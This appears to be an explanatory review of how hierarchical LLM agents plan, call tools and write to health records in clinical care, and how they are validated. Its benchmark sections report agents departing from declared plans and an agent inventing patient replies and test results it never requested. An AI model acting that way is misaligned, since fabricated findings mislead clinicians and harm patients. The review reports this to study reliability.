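# Validating hierarchical LLM agents that plan and call tools for clinical tasks

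## What a clinical agent does and what validating it means

A clinical agent is a system that uses a large language model to carry out a medical task over several steps. It might look up a patient's laboratory results, run a dosing calculator, draft a referral letter or, where a hospital permits it, place an order. Computers have given medical advice since the 1970s, when a program called MYCIN recommended antibiotics using hand-written rules. In 2018, researchers evaluated an autonomous system that detected diabetic eye disease in primary care. Both systems followed a sequence of steps set by their designers. In an agent, the language model picks each step after the result of the last one comes back, so nobody knows the exact sequence beforehand. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) traces this history and counts 557 studies of medical agents published between January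 2022 and July 2026.

### The agent loop

Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, describe the agent loop as a cycle of planning, acting, checking the result and adjusting, which ends when the agent completes the task, passes it to a person or halts. Suppose a ward doctor asks an agent to deal with a patient's low potassium. The agent requests the latest blood result, which is low. It then requests the patient's kidney function and current drugs, because both affect how much potassium is safe. Next, it runs a calculator and drafts orders for potassium and a repeat blood test. If the first result had been normal, the agent would have had no reason to take the later steps.

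The model itself does none of this. "An LLM cannot act; it can only produce text," writes Weber (2026) in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*. The model produces a tool call, a structured request that names a piece of software and supplies its inputs, such as the patient's number and the test wanted. The surrounding system holds the passwords, runs the request and adds the result to the model's next prompt. Because every action passes through ordinary software, a hospital can add a safety check there.

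The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Weber applies it to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. The safety questions below arise from a narrower sense, in which an agent is a language model run in a loop where each result shapes the next action.

### One loop, or a planner above executors

The simplest agent is a single loop, a pattern called reason-and-act, or ReAct. It can plan by writing a to-do list in its first step and then working through it. But the list is only text in the prompt, and nothing stops the model from skipping an item later.

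A hierarchical agent has at least two levels. A planner at the upper level splits the task into sub-plans, each with its own goal, inputs and expected result. An executor at the lower level carries out a sub-plan with tools and reports back. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, treats the upper level's plan as an ordered list of subgoals, $g_1$ to $g_n$. For each subgoal $g_i$, the lower level chooses an action $a_t$ based on the current observation $o_t$, receives the next observation, and keeps trying to satisfy $g_i$. In the potassium case, $g_1$ could be to determine whether the patient needs replacement, $g_2$ to work out a safe dose, and $g_3$ to prepare the order and the follow-up test.

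Weber also describes deeper versions, in which intermediate planners refine the coarse plan from the planner above them. All of these differ from a fixed workflow, in which a programmer has written the sequence of steps, including any branches, and the model only fills them in. They also differ from a panel of models that debate a diagnosis as equals, which is a multi-agent system but has no level that assigns work to another.

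Agents can often depart from a plan that is in their prompt but not enforced by software, at least outside medicine. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) ran three language models on web, software-repair and simulated household tasks. In one condition, the model wrote a plan and a plain reason-and-act loop received it as context. The researchers then checked whether the loop had carried out the planned steps in order, allowing for extra steps in between. They report that it did so in 22–45% of runs on three of the four benchmarks, though the full results include one model at 12% on the software tasks. The loop followed longer plans less often. With DeepSeek-V4 on Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, it followed 73% of the shortest plans and about 6% of those with more than ten steps.

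In another condition, software sent each task to an executor built for the type of plan the model had chosen, which ensured that the steps ran in the planned order. Success rose from 0.36 to 0.44 on the software tasks, where hierarchical execution did best. It rose from 0.48 to 0.92 on the household tasks, but the best method there was trying several candidate plans and keeping the most promising run, so that gain is not evidence for hierarchy. An agent isn't always wrong to depart from its plan, since a result halfway through can make a later step pointless. But if nothing makes the executor follow the plan, a clinician who reads it before the agent starts learns little about what will happen.

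### Reading the record and changing it

Most of a clinical agent's tool calls go to the electronic health record (EHR), the system that holds a patient's history, results, medication list and orders. Staff record information in the EHR and also act on what it contains. For example, a nurse gives a drug because the EHR contains an order for it.

Outside software commonly connects to the EHR through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard from Health Level 7 (HL7). FHIR divides a record into units called resources, with separate types for patients, allergies, laboratory observations and so on. There are 145 types, according to the US government's page *HL7 FHIR*. The National Library of Medicine's tutorial *Health Data Standards and Terminologies* gives the example of a blood culture, whose resource has separate fields for the test, the patient, the time, the person who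 performed it and the bacterium found, so a program can read any of them without interpreting a sentence.

Programs work on resources with four web commands. GET reads a resource, POST creates one, PUT updates one and DELETE removes one. The last three are write actions, which change what the next person or program will find in the record and, for an order, what happens to the patient.

A hospital can grant these powers separately. *SMART App Launch*, HL7's specification for permissions, has one letter each for create, read, update, delete and search, so an agent with the permission `patient/Observation.rs` can read and search one patient's observations but cannot alter them. The permissions are fairly coarse, though. HL7 notes that an app with permission to add blood pressure readings can add other observations too, and permission to create an order covers a tenfold overdose as well as a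 correct dose.

HL7 warns that a search of the record may return the usual success code but omit entries that the agent's user isn't allowed to see. An empty result from an allergy search may therefore mean that the patient has no allergies or that the agent can't see them. Mistaking one for the other does no harm until a write action depends on it.

In the United States, apps have better access for reading health records than for writing to them. *Beyond Traditional APIs* (2025), a government presentation of American Hospital Association survey data, reports that 87% of hospitals let patients reach their records through apps in 2024, while 65% accepted data that patients submitted through apps. Those submissions are data such as patients' own measurements, not orders. This may change, as *Listening Session Health IT Policymaking on the Horizon* (2025), another government presentation, lists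 moving "beyond read-only interactions" among its aims.

### Why a wrong action is worse than a wrong answer

When a chatbot gives a doctor a wrong potassium value, the doctor can check the chart and discard the answer. Doctors will sometimes fail to do this, and bad advice can cause harm, but the error has to get past the person making the decision.

No such obstacle stops a false entry in the record. Suppose an agent writes a penicillin allergy into the wrong patient's chart. The pharmacy software then warns against penicillin, the next doctor picks a second-choice antibiotic, and an agent that summarizes the chart a month later repeats the allergy as fact. The doctor and the summarizing agent have little reason to doubt the allergy, because the EHR is where they would check it.

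*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for academic hospitals, describes the same problem in chains of agents. A diagnostic agent passes a recommendation to a scheduling agent, which triggers a request to an insurer, and each treats what it receives as authoritative. By the time a person checks, a mistake may be in several systems, including one outside the hospital. The guide therefore focuses on the delay between an action and its discovery. It also warns that an agent working from hour-old data may take an action that was right for the patient an hour ago but no longer is.

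Some write actions are much easier to recover from than others. In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, Liu and Liu (2026) discuss robots and other devices that act physically on patients. They argue that what a machine may do should depend not only on its competence but also on whether people could detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and whether its consequences would stay within bounds. These questions also apply to actions in the EHR. Someone will probably notice a mistaken appointment and cancel it, but a mistaken potassium infusion may show up only in the next blood test, after the patient has received the drug. Similarly, the table of controls in *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* requires no human review for reading data, a clinician's sign-off for a drafted message to a patient, and explicit approval of each action for changing a medication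 list or placing an order.

### How much authority the agent has

The harm an agent can do depends heavily on what it may do without a person's agreement. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, November 2026) proposes a five-level scale.

| Level | Name | Low potassium, as an illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The system shows the trend in the results and the hospital's protocol. |
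| A1 | Advisory decision support | The system recommends a dose. The doctor writes the order. |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The system prepares the order. Nothing happens until the doctor approves it for this patient. |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The system places the order itself if the case falls within limits that doctors set earlier. |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The system manages the patient's potassium over days, changing doses and tests as results arrive. |

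Two boundaries matter most. The first, between A1 and A2, is what Liu and Liu call the action-enablement boundary. At A1 a person still has to turn the advice into an order, and will often notice a problem while doing so. At A2 the order is already prepared, so Liu and Liu require a human to authorize it explicitly, with adequate information, and for that particular case. A doctor who signs forty prepared orders in two minutes is hardly authorizing them with adequate information, and a workflow labeled A2 that leaves no time for more does not meet this requirement.

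People stop approving individual cases at the delegation boundary, between A2 and A3. At A3 they still exercise control, but they do it by setting general limits in advance on what the agent may do. Several other schemes draw a line at about this point. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* places its critical transition between advice and delegated execution. A draft Utah law, described in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), has a separate class for systems that execute a clinical action before a provider reviews it. An earlier scale, in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025), does not reach this boundary, because even at its highest level, L3, agents queue their actions for a human's sign-off.

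Liu and Liu assign a level to a task and an action within a particular workflow, not to a model. The same model in one hospital might summarize charts (A0), prepare potassium orders for signature (A2) and send appointment reminders unprompted (A3). If the hospital removes the signature step, the potassium task moves from A2 to A3 even though the model is the same. The level depends only on who or what has the authority to execute the action and whether a human authorizes the individual case. Liu and Liu use other features, such as how strongly the output influences the decision and how long the agent's actions extend over time, to describe a system further. Fan and colleagues reach the same view of autonomy in their literature review.

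The scale ranks authority rather than danger, so advice on a chemotherapy dose (A1) could easily do more harm than an automatic reminder (A3). Liu and Liu expect A1 or A2 to remain the right level for some uses, so A4 is not the goal for every system. Their scale is still a proposal, and they leave it to independent researchers to test whether different people would assign the same system to the same level.

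### What validation means

Validating an agent means gathering evidence that it performs well enough on a specific task, in a specific setting, with a specific level of authority. Ye and colleagues similarly say that evaluation should show a system is good enough for a stated use, within stated limits, at a particular level of autonomy. In *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*, Bruce (2026) reports that the American Medical Association's October 2026 governance framework makes evidence the condition for giving an agent clinical authority. Liu and Liu propose documenting the link between evidence and authority in an "autonomy safety case", alongside a record of the agent's permissions that they call an automation scope of practice.

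The claim covers an agent, a task and a setting, and any one of these parts can fail while the others hold. The agent is the model together with its prompts, tools and permissions. A company can change a proprietary model without notice, so Fan and colleagues want studies to report the model's version and the dates of access. Skill at one task, such as replacing potassium, is weak evidence of skill at another, such as adjusting insulin. Fan and colleagues also caution against equating good results on MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of past patient records, with operation inside a hospital's live systems.

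Authority is probably the easiest part to overlook. In a short review of clinical agents, Ardic (2026) classes human oversight as a deployment safeguard, not a capability of the agent. If an agent does well while doctors correct its drafts, the results reflect the combined performance of the agent and the doctors. They support continued use at A2 but are much weaker evidence for use at A3, where the corrections would stop.

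The claim also covers more than the final answer. Roberts and Kowalczyk argue that evaluators should ask whether the agent completed the right workflow with permitted actions, escalated when it should have, and did all of this reliably. An agent might open another patient's chart by mistake, still arrive at the correct potassium dose, and get full marks on a test that grades only the dose.

Researchers can test such claims with three kinds of evidence. In simulation, they run the agent on test cases in a sandbox, a closed copy of a health record system, where they can repeat a task many times and wrong orders don't reach patients. In comparisons with clinicians, they give the agent and physicians the same cases and grade both against a common standard. In supervised use, the agent works in real care while clinicians review what it does.

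Fan and colleagues sort studies into five levels, from lowest to highest: fixed question sets, interactive benchmarks for agents, past patient records, external evaluation, and prospective tests in working clinics. They found that public benchmarks, simulations, past records and small expert assessments dominate the evidence so far. They also warn that even a study at the top level does not by itself establish that a system is safe or effective. A successful trial of potassium orders that doctors sign would give a hospital no direct evidence about unsigned orders.

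## How a clinical task is split into sub-plans

There are three common ways to plan a clinical task: a single loop, a planner above executors, and a coordinator that hands parts of the case to specialist agents. The designs differ mainly in what passes from one level to the next and who may change the plan. Scoring one patient's risk of stroke is a small task, but it shows why both differences matter.

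### An example: one patient's stroke risk

Consider a constructed case. A 68-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm in which clots can form in the heart and travel to the brain. Anticoagulants prevent many of these strokes but raise the risk of bleeding, so her doctor wants a stroke-risk score before deciding whether to prescribe one. A planner might write four sub-plans:

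1. Find her age and any history of heart failure, high blood pressure (hypertension), diabetes, stroke or vascular disease. Return a yes or no for each, with the entry in the record that supports it.
2. Calculate the score from those answers.
3. Check her kidney function, current drugs and history of bleeding.
4. Draft a recommendation from the score and the bleeding check, for the doctor to approve.

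The calculation can't start until the history is ready. The bleeding check can run at the same time as either, and the draft needs the results of all the other steps.

The European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guideline uses a score called CHA₂DS₂-VA. *Spotlight on the 2024 ESC/EACTS management of atrial fibrillation guidelines* lists the points that make up the score. According to *Timing of stroke risk reassessment in atrial fibrillation patients*, the guideline recommends an anticoagulant at 2 points or more, suggests considering one at 1 point and advises against one at 0. Suppose this patient has hypertension, but it appears only in the text of an old clinic note and not in her coded list of diagnoses.

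| Risk factor | Points if present | Agent reads the note | Agent misses the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hypertension | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Age 65–74 (2 points from age 75) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier stroke or similar event | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Vascular disease | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 2 | 1 |
| European guideline | | Anticoagulant recommended | Anticoagulant to be considered |

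The quality measures in the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026) are still based on the 2023 American guideline. That guideline uses an older version of the score that adds a point for female sex, so the missed note lowers this patient's total from 3 to 2. According to The Clinical Times' *Atrial fibrillation*, a woman with a score of 3 gets a class 1 recommendation for anticoagulation, the strongest kind, while a woman with a score of 2 gets class 2a. For class 2a, the guideline says anticoagulation "is reasonable" (reproduced in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle*).

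So under both guidelines the error turns a firm recommendation into a discretionary one, and a doctor worried about bleeding might well decide against the drug. This difference may shrink. The American College of Cardiology's *SINGLE-AF* (2026) covers a trial comparing anticoagulants with no anticoagulant in patients at intermediate risk, and Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Vorhofflimmern* (2026) reports that the drugs protect even these patients.

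Only the first sub-plan went wrong here. The calculator added the points correctly and the draft followed the guideline for a score of 1, so a doctor who checked only the arithmetic and the recommendation would find no errors.

### A single loop that plans as it goes

In a single loop, one model does all of this work, so nothing passes between levels. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) found this design in 42 of 70 open-source agent projects.

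The model can revise the plan at any point, and some cases require this. For example, if it finds amlodipine, a common treatment for high blood pressure, in a patient's drug list, it can search her notes for hypertension even though that search was not in the plan.

The same freedom causes the problems that Wei describes. No software forces the model to follow its plan, so the model may calculate the score before it has the full history. Nothing limits how often it retries a failed step. If it changes its plan halfway, the new plan can overwrite the old one, so a reviewer cannot tell which plan governed which action. Wei proposes a fixed graph of steps. If a step fails, the system first retries it, then repairs that part of the graph, and writes a new version of the plan only when both have failed. Wei reports no experiments on this design, so evidence for it has to come from systems that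 researchers have built and measured.

### A planner that writes sub-plans for executors

*MedAgent-Pro* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that diagnoses conditions from medical images and other patient data. It separates planning for a disease from assessing each patient. To plan for glaucoma, for example, the system searches more than 4,000 articles from MedlinePlus, a public health-information site, and retrieves the five most relevant passages. A model condenses these into a procedure and a list of indicators, the findings that count for or against the diagnosis. The model then writes the plan as a file of steps, each naming one tool, the type of data the tool needs and the type it returns.

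For each patient, the model drops the steps whose inputs are unavailable. A patient with a photograph of the retina but no visual-field test keeps only the steps that work from the photograph. One tool outlines the optic disc and the cup at its center, and a short program computes the ratio between them, which is a key indicator for glaucoma. After each step the system assigns one of three statuses:

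- *Continue*: the result is an intermediate one and looks reliable, so the next step may use it.
- *Terminate*: the result is an intermediate one and looks unreliable, so this line of analysis stops.
- *Complete*: the result is one of the indicators on the list.

As Wang and colleagues write the rule, a result that is itself an indicator counts as complete without the reliability check. The system then computes a risk score

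$$\rho = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the value of indicator $i$ and $w_i$ is a weight that the model sets with the guideline text in view. It makes the diagnosis by comparing $\rho$ with a threshold.

In this design, the patient level receives a list of steps with fixed input and output types and returns a set of indicator values. It may skip a step or stop, but it cannot add one. This makes the workup uniform, as intended, but uniformity would not help the woman with atrial fibrillation if the plan looked for hypertension only among coded diagnoses. The weighted sum has a related weakness, since an indicator dropped for lack of data adds nothing to $\rho$, just like one with a value of zero, unless the model adjusts the other weights to compensate.

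In MRI analysis, a single job can run from raw scanner data through half a dozen tools to a written report, and each tool needs files that earlier ones produced. Long, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BCER Agent*, built a planner–executor system for such jobs and named its parts after the body:

- The Brain, a language model, writes a sketch of the steps. It cannot run tools or handle file paths.
- The Cerebellum compiles the sketch into a graph, in which each node is a tool call and each link a dependency. It checks the sketch against the rules for the task, fills in defaults and obvious links, and starts a node only when the nodes before it have finished.
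- The Extremity is the library of MRI tools.
- The Reflector repairs failed steps.

The plan uses symbols for earlier results, such as a token for "the output of the segmentation step", and the Cerebellum replaces each symbol with the real file just before the tool call. Long and colleagues call this binding. It gives the tool an existing file instead of a path made up by a language model.

When a required step fails, the Reflector checks its inputs, the error message and the available files. It tries fixed rules first and uses a language model to write a small patch only if they don't work. The Cerebellum then reruns the failed step, or a small group of steps around it, and keeps everything that had already succeeded. The planner determines what the workflow should contain, and the Reflector may change how a failed part runs.

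A graph like this could make the stroke calculation wait for a search of the clinic notes, but only if the sketch or the compiler's rules included that search. Local repair would not add it later, because a search of coded diagnoses that runs normally and finds no hypertension is not a failed step.

### A coordinator that assigns specialist agents

Some systems divide a case by expertise rather than by stage. Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, judged that about 82% of 49 healthcare agent studies fully implemented a multi-agent design. Not all such designs have a coordinator. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports that 45% of clinical multi-agent studies used pipelines in which each agent hands its output to the next, 36% used a supervisor that delegates and combines, and 9% used voting. Google's diagnostic system AMIE (compared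 with physicians in a later section) has used one agent to talk with the patient and another to plan care.

*Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coordinator for diagnosing headaches that may have a dangerous cause. Doctors look for "red flags" such as a stiff neck or a sudden, violent onset, and the system has seven specialist agents that each look for one red flag. The coordinator reads a description of the patient and returns a short structured message that names the specialists to call, gives a reason of at most 30 words and includes supporting quotations from the description. The chosen specialists then work in parallel, and each returns a yes or no with an explanation.

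The coordinator, especially when it runs on a small model, sometimes lists a specialist agent but doesn't call it. In one illustration, it identified signs of temporal arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness, but never started the agent for it. Wu and colleagues therefore added ordinary software that tracks which agents are pending and which have finished, and starts any that the coordinator missed. Because this software works from the coordinator's list, it cannot catch a specialist that the coordinator should have listed but didn't. Wu and colleagues name such misrouting as a remaining source of error.

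Only the coordinator decides which specialists look at the case. The specialists cannot bring in another specialist or dispute each other's answers. Wu and colleagues suggest adding these abilities as a future improvement. A coordinator could also send a hard case to a stronger model, a form of review that a later section covers.

How much a handoff must contain depends on the task. In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026), one agent explores a simulated house and passes a note such as "egg 2, found at: countertop 1" to a second agent, which picks up the egg. The second agent needs little else. In a clinical task, the handoff "Hypertension: no" omits whether the first agent searched the clinical notes or only the diagnosis codes, so the second agent can't tell that a search is missing. If it received "no hypertension among coded diagnoses, notes not searched" instead, it could ask for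 that search.

### Ways that plans fail

A plan can lack a step, such as a request for the clinic notes. It can also contain the right steps but not the links between them, so that the calculation runs on whatever answers have arrived. Models have been worse at planning these links than at listing steps. Wei cites a benchmark in which even GPT-4, now an old model, did 15% worse at planning a graph of steps than at planning a sequence.

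Steps can be too coarse or too fine. A single sub-plan called "assess stroke risk" might return only "1", which would give a doctor no way to find the missing point. If the task is instead split so that one executor reads the drug list and another checks the diagnoses for hypertension, nothing prompts either executor to connect amlodipine on the drug list with hypertension.

An agent can reach the correct final answer even if its plan is badly divided. *OrchestraBench* (2026) includes 20 arithmetic tasks that divide naturally into three steps. It measures how many of the intermediate results a plan recovers, how far the number of steps is from three and how many steps are wasted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every final answer right whether it planned or answered in one step, but it recovered all the intermediate results with a plan and only 37% without one. These problems are far simpler than clinical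 tasks, but the same measures would apply. A clinical benchmark could check whether an agent established each risk factor as well as whether it reached a score of 2.

Finally, a planner may fail to revise its plan after a step goes wrong. In a shopping task in *Planner Matters!* (2026), the executor clicked through to the wrong page and the planner kept issuing the same subgoal. A clinical agent might similarly keep requesting the result of a blood test that the laboratory has canceled. Replanning can also help when nothing has failed. On research questions, the system in *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) scored 92.0% when it broke down each part of the task after the results it depended on had come back, and 90.5% when it planned everything at the start. A hospital might accept that small loss in return for a plan that a clinician can read in advance.

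### Whether splitting the work helps

The most direct clinical evidence comes from Long and colleagues, who ran four controllers on 1,030 MRI cases across eight tasks. All four had the same tools, and the main comparison used the same language model. The first was a plain reason-and-act loop, and each later controller added something to the one before. In the table, the first figure is the share of cases in which the agent produced every required step and output, and the second is the share of required milestones it reached.

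| Controller | All tasks | Prostate report | Cardiac report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 65% / 74% | 0% / 46% | 0% / 22% |
| Loop with binding | 83% / 90% | 0% / 72% | 63% / 66% |
| Loop with binding and repair | 87% / 95% | 0% / 72% | 88% / 89% |
| Full BCER, with a compiled plan | 99% / 99% | 99% / 99% | 93% / 93% |

The kinds of failure also changed. The plain loop failed mostly because of wrong file paths and mismatched inputs. Binding removed many of these errors, and most of the remaining failures were missing steps. Repair did not help with the prostate report, where the loop still left out part of the workflow, and only the compiled plan fixed this. On short tasks such as removing noise from a scan, the loop with binding and repair already scored at or near 100%, so the plan could add little.

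These results measure task completion, and Long and colleagues state that they do not measure diagnostic accuracy. A report could contain every required section and still be wrong about the patient. The compiler also checks plans against rules for the task, and the score is based on the task's required steps, so some of the gain may come from people having told the system what a complete workflow looks like. Giving the system this information is a legitimate way to build a safe agent, but it makes the results weaker evidence that a model can plan an unfamiliar case.

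Wang and colleagues measured diagnostic accuracy as they added parts to GPT-4o. For glaucoma, GPT-4o alone had a balanced accuracy of 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the plan raised this to 75.9%, then adding measurement tools raised it to 88.5% and reliability checks to 90.4%. For heart disease, the same four setups scored 56.8%, 63.3%, 73.4% and 77.8%. The plan clearly helped, but they did not test the measurement tools without it, so it is unknown how much the tools would have helped alone.

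#### Heavy workloads

Splitting a task can also help by keeping unrelated material out of a model's prompt. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave agents batches of 5 to 80 tasks. The tasks were finding research abstracts, extracting fields from discharge notes and calculating doses. Either a single agent received the whole batch, or an orchestrator sent each task to its own worker, which had one tool.

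Across four models, the single agent's accuracy fell from 73.1% with 5 tasks to 16.6% with 80. With an orchestrator and workers, it fell from 90.6% to 65.3%. The best model, GPT-4.1-mini, fell from 96% to 33.9% as a single agent but still scored 91.4% with an orchestrator. At 80 tasks, it used 3.9 million tokens (the units of text vendors charge for) as a single agent and 60,000 with an orchestrator. Orchestration was about three times slower for batches of 5 and almost three times faster for batches of 80.

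The study's 80 tasks were independent of one another, so the orchestrator had no dependencies to plan, and a simple program that opened a fresh prompt for each task might have done as well. The study is good evidence against putting many patients' tasks into one prompt, but it has little bearing on whether a planner helps with one complicated patient.

#### Specialists with and without criteria

Wu and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the split. They tested five open models on 90 published headache cases, using either a single model or the coordinator and specialists. They also varied the instructions, giving either a bare question ("Does this patient have papilledema?") or a definition and decision rules from clinical guidelines. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of reported red flags that were correct with the share of actual red flags that were found.

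With bare questions, splitting the work among specialists improved F1 only for the largest model, Qwen-30b, from 0.542 to 0.563. F1 fell for the other four models, with Qwen-8b dropping from 0.557 to 0.376. With guideline criteria, the specialists scored higher than the single model in all five cases. But the criteria had lowered the single model's score every time, possibly because one prompt then had to include the rules for seven red flags. Specialists with criteria scored higher than the single model with bare questions in four cases and slightly lower for Llama-3.1-8b.

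The split seems to have helped mostly by giving each agent a short, relevant set of rules. Even the best version had an F1 of 0.605 and missed about a fifth of the red flags, which Wu and colleagues consider insufficient for clinical use.

#### The stroke study

*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a multi-agent system that recommends treatment for acute stroke, using about 1,900 cases from two hospitals and published reports. Averaged across the language models tested, the system lowered the share of cases with a hallucination (invented content) from 33.6% to 20.6%, and the share with an omission from 38.5% to 24.5%. With DeepSeek-R1, the accuracy of its recommendations rose from 68.5% to 83.0%.

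Despite its name, the system is a fixed pipeline with no planner that sets sub-plans. One model summarizes the case, a prompt written with clinicians leads the next model through four diagnostic steps, and the answer must be one of four options. When Yan and colleagues compared the parts, the short reasoning path added 6.3 percentage points to treatment accuracy, the fixed options added 3.8, and the summary added 0.6. For classifying the cause of the stroke, the summary added 4.1 points and the fixed options took away 5.1. The models working alone answered in free text that an automated grader had to interpret, so they differed from the pipeline in more than how the work was divided.

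The gain in safety is worth having, and a hospital could get it without a planning agent. But about one case in five still contained something invented, and about one in four left something out. In a separate test, 12 physicians made correct treatment decisions 88.6% of the time with the system's output and 73.1% without it. This supports using the system to advise doctors, but the test did not compare splitting the task with leaving it whole.

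#### What it costs

*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) compared general-purpose agents with plain models. The main agent was OpenManus, an open-source system running on Meta's Llama-4, with tools for browsing the web and running code.

| Test | Llama-4 alone | Best OpenManus version | Tokens per case, alone and as agent |
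|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated consultations, exam-style cases | 51.4% | 60.3% | 14,576 and 168,957 |
| Simulated consultations, hospital records | 21.0% | 28.0% | 14,885 and 184,227 |
| Hard medical questions | 23.2% | 30.3% | 276 and 29,150 |

Only the gain on the hard medical questions was statistically significant. On those questions, GPT-4.1 without any agent scored 28.8%, close to the OpenManus result. For the exam-style consultations, the best version took 69 seconds per case, against 32 for Llama-4 alone. It also made up information, such as a patient's reply to a question or the result of a test it had never requested. A filter caught most of these inventions, but some got through in 36% of the exam-style cases. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between affected and unaffected cases.

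These models are well behind those available at the end of 2026, so their accuracies are a poor guide to how current agents perform. The benchmark also gives only indirect evidence about hierarchy. The three layers of OpenManus are software layers, from a basic agent to one that calls tools, rather than a planner above executors. Manus, a commercial system with a planner, an executor and a verifier, scored 16.1% on the hard questions, below plain Llama-4. But its developer does not disclose how it works, so it is unclear whether the planning or something else caused the low score.

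#### When a planner is worth having

Tests outside medicine suggest that the benefit of splitting a task depends heavily on its length. In *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026), removing task decomposition from an agent that operates a phone cut its success by 26 percentage points on longer tasks, but decomposition brought no significant gain on short, single-screen ones. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a planner and executor with a single agent on business software. The planner and executor had their largest gain, 6.8 points, on a platform where tasks often involve linked records, but did slightly worse than the single agent on another platform. They cost $1.41 per task on average, compared with $1.22 for the single agent.

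*Agentic systems in computational pathology* proposes that an agent is easiest to justify when the evidence comes from varied sources that no single validated model can take in, the next step depends on an intermediate result, and a person can inspect the evidence behind the output. Many MRI reports plausibly meet all three conditions. The stroke-risk score mostly does not, because its six risk factors and its arithmetic are the same for every patient. For that score, a hospital would probably do better with a fixed workflow in which a language model always searches the notes for hypertension and ordinary code adds up the points.

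## How agents call clinical tools and read patient records

Every step of a plan eventually becomes one or more tool calls, and a sound plan can fail because of one wrong field in one call. Take the ward agent that deals with low potassium. After reading the blood results, its model drafts an order by producing a line like this constructed one:

`draft_order(patient="4471", drug="KCL-ORAL", dose=40, unit="mmol")`

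### One tool call from start to finish

The model first chooses a tool from the list in its prompt. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test in simulated health records that a later section covers, the list includes tools that read data such as laboratory results, diagnoses and clinical notes, and tools that create drug orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. The model can pick the wrong tool, or describe an order in its summary without calling the tool that places it.

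The model then fills in the parameters, here the patient's number, a drug code, a dose and a unit. Ordinary software checks them before running the call, and the model reads the result. Errors can occur at each of these steps, and software can reject some of them without a model.

| Point in the call | What software can reject | What software will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tool | A tool that doesn't exist or that the agent has no permission to use | A real tool that doesn't suit the task |
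| Patient identifier | A number that matches no patient | Another real patient's number, if the agent may open any chart |
| Drug code | A code that isn't on the hospital's list | The code for a different form of the same drug |
| Dose | A missing dose, text in place of a number, or a dose above a fixed limit | A plausible dose that is wrong for this patient |
| Unit | A unit that the tool doesn't accept | An accepted unit that doesn't belong with the number |
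| Result | An error message or no reply | An incomplete result that arrives as a success |
| The model's reading | A quoted value that appears nowhere in the result | A real value from the wrong date |

Suppose the model writes "g" instead of "mmol" in an order for 40 mmol of potassium chloride. The order is now for 40 g, about thirteen times the intended dose. If the tool accepts both units, only a maximum dose for this drug would stop the order. The next section covers limits like this, which are checks on clinical content.

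A hospital can also have software, rather than the model, fill in some fields of a tool call. If the software takes the patient's number from the chart the doctor has open, the model can't order potassium for a different patient. Long and colleagues did much the same with file paths in their MRI system.

In *MedCalc-Pro*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2026) built an agent that checks the inputs to a medical calculator before running it. Software first checks that every required value is present, has the right type, is one of the allowed options and uses the expected unit. The agent then compares the values with the patient's notes. If it finds an error at any stage, it uses the error message to extract the values again. On 62 cases in which one calculator needs another's result, removing the software checks and the comparison with the notes lowered the share of correctly extracted values from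 88.5% to 68.8%, and the share of correct final scores from 75.8% to 64.5%. Zhao and colleagues removed both together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

Checking a record's format does little to make its content accurate. *Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* (2026) describes a system that turns clinical notes into FHIR resources. When its output no longer had to match the FHIR schema, its score for valid output fell from 0.96 to 0.56, but its score for recognizing medical terms barely changed, from 0.88 to 0.86. In one example, a plain LLM recorded hypertension from a single raised blood pressure reading. That entry could be valid FHIR and would still add a point to the patient's stroke risk score.

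### Why a tool should do the arithmetic

To calculate a score unaided, a model has to extract the patient's values, recall the formula and do the arithmetic. A calculator handles the formula and the arithmetic. It also always gives the same output for the same inputs, so a hospital can test it once and rely on it afterward. Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, divides the work the same way: "validated tools should compute, whereas language models should route, explain, and contextualize."

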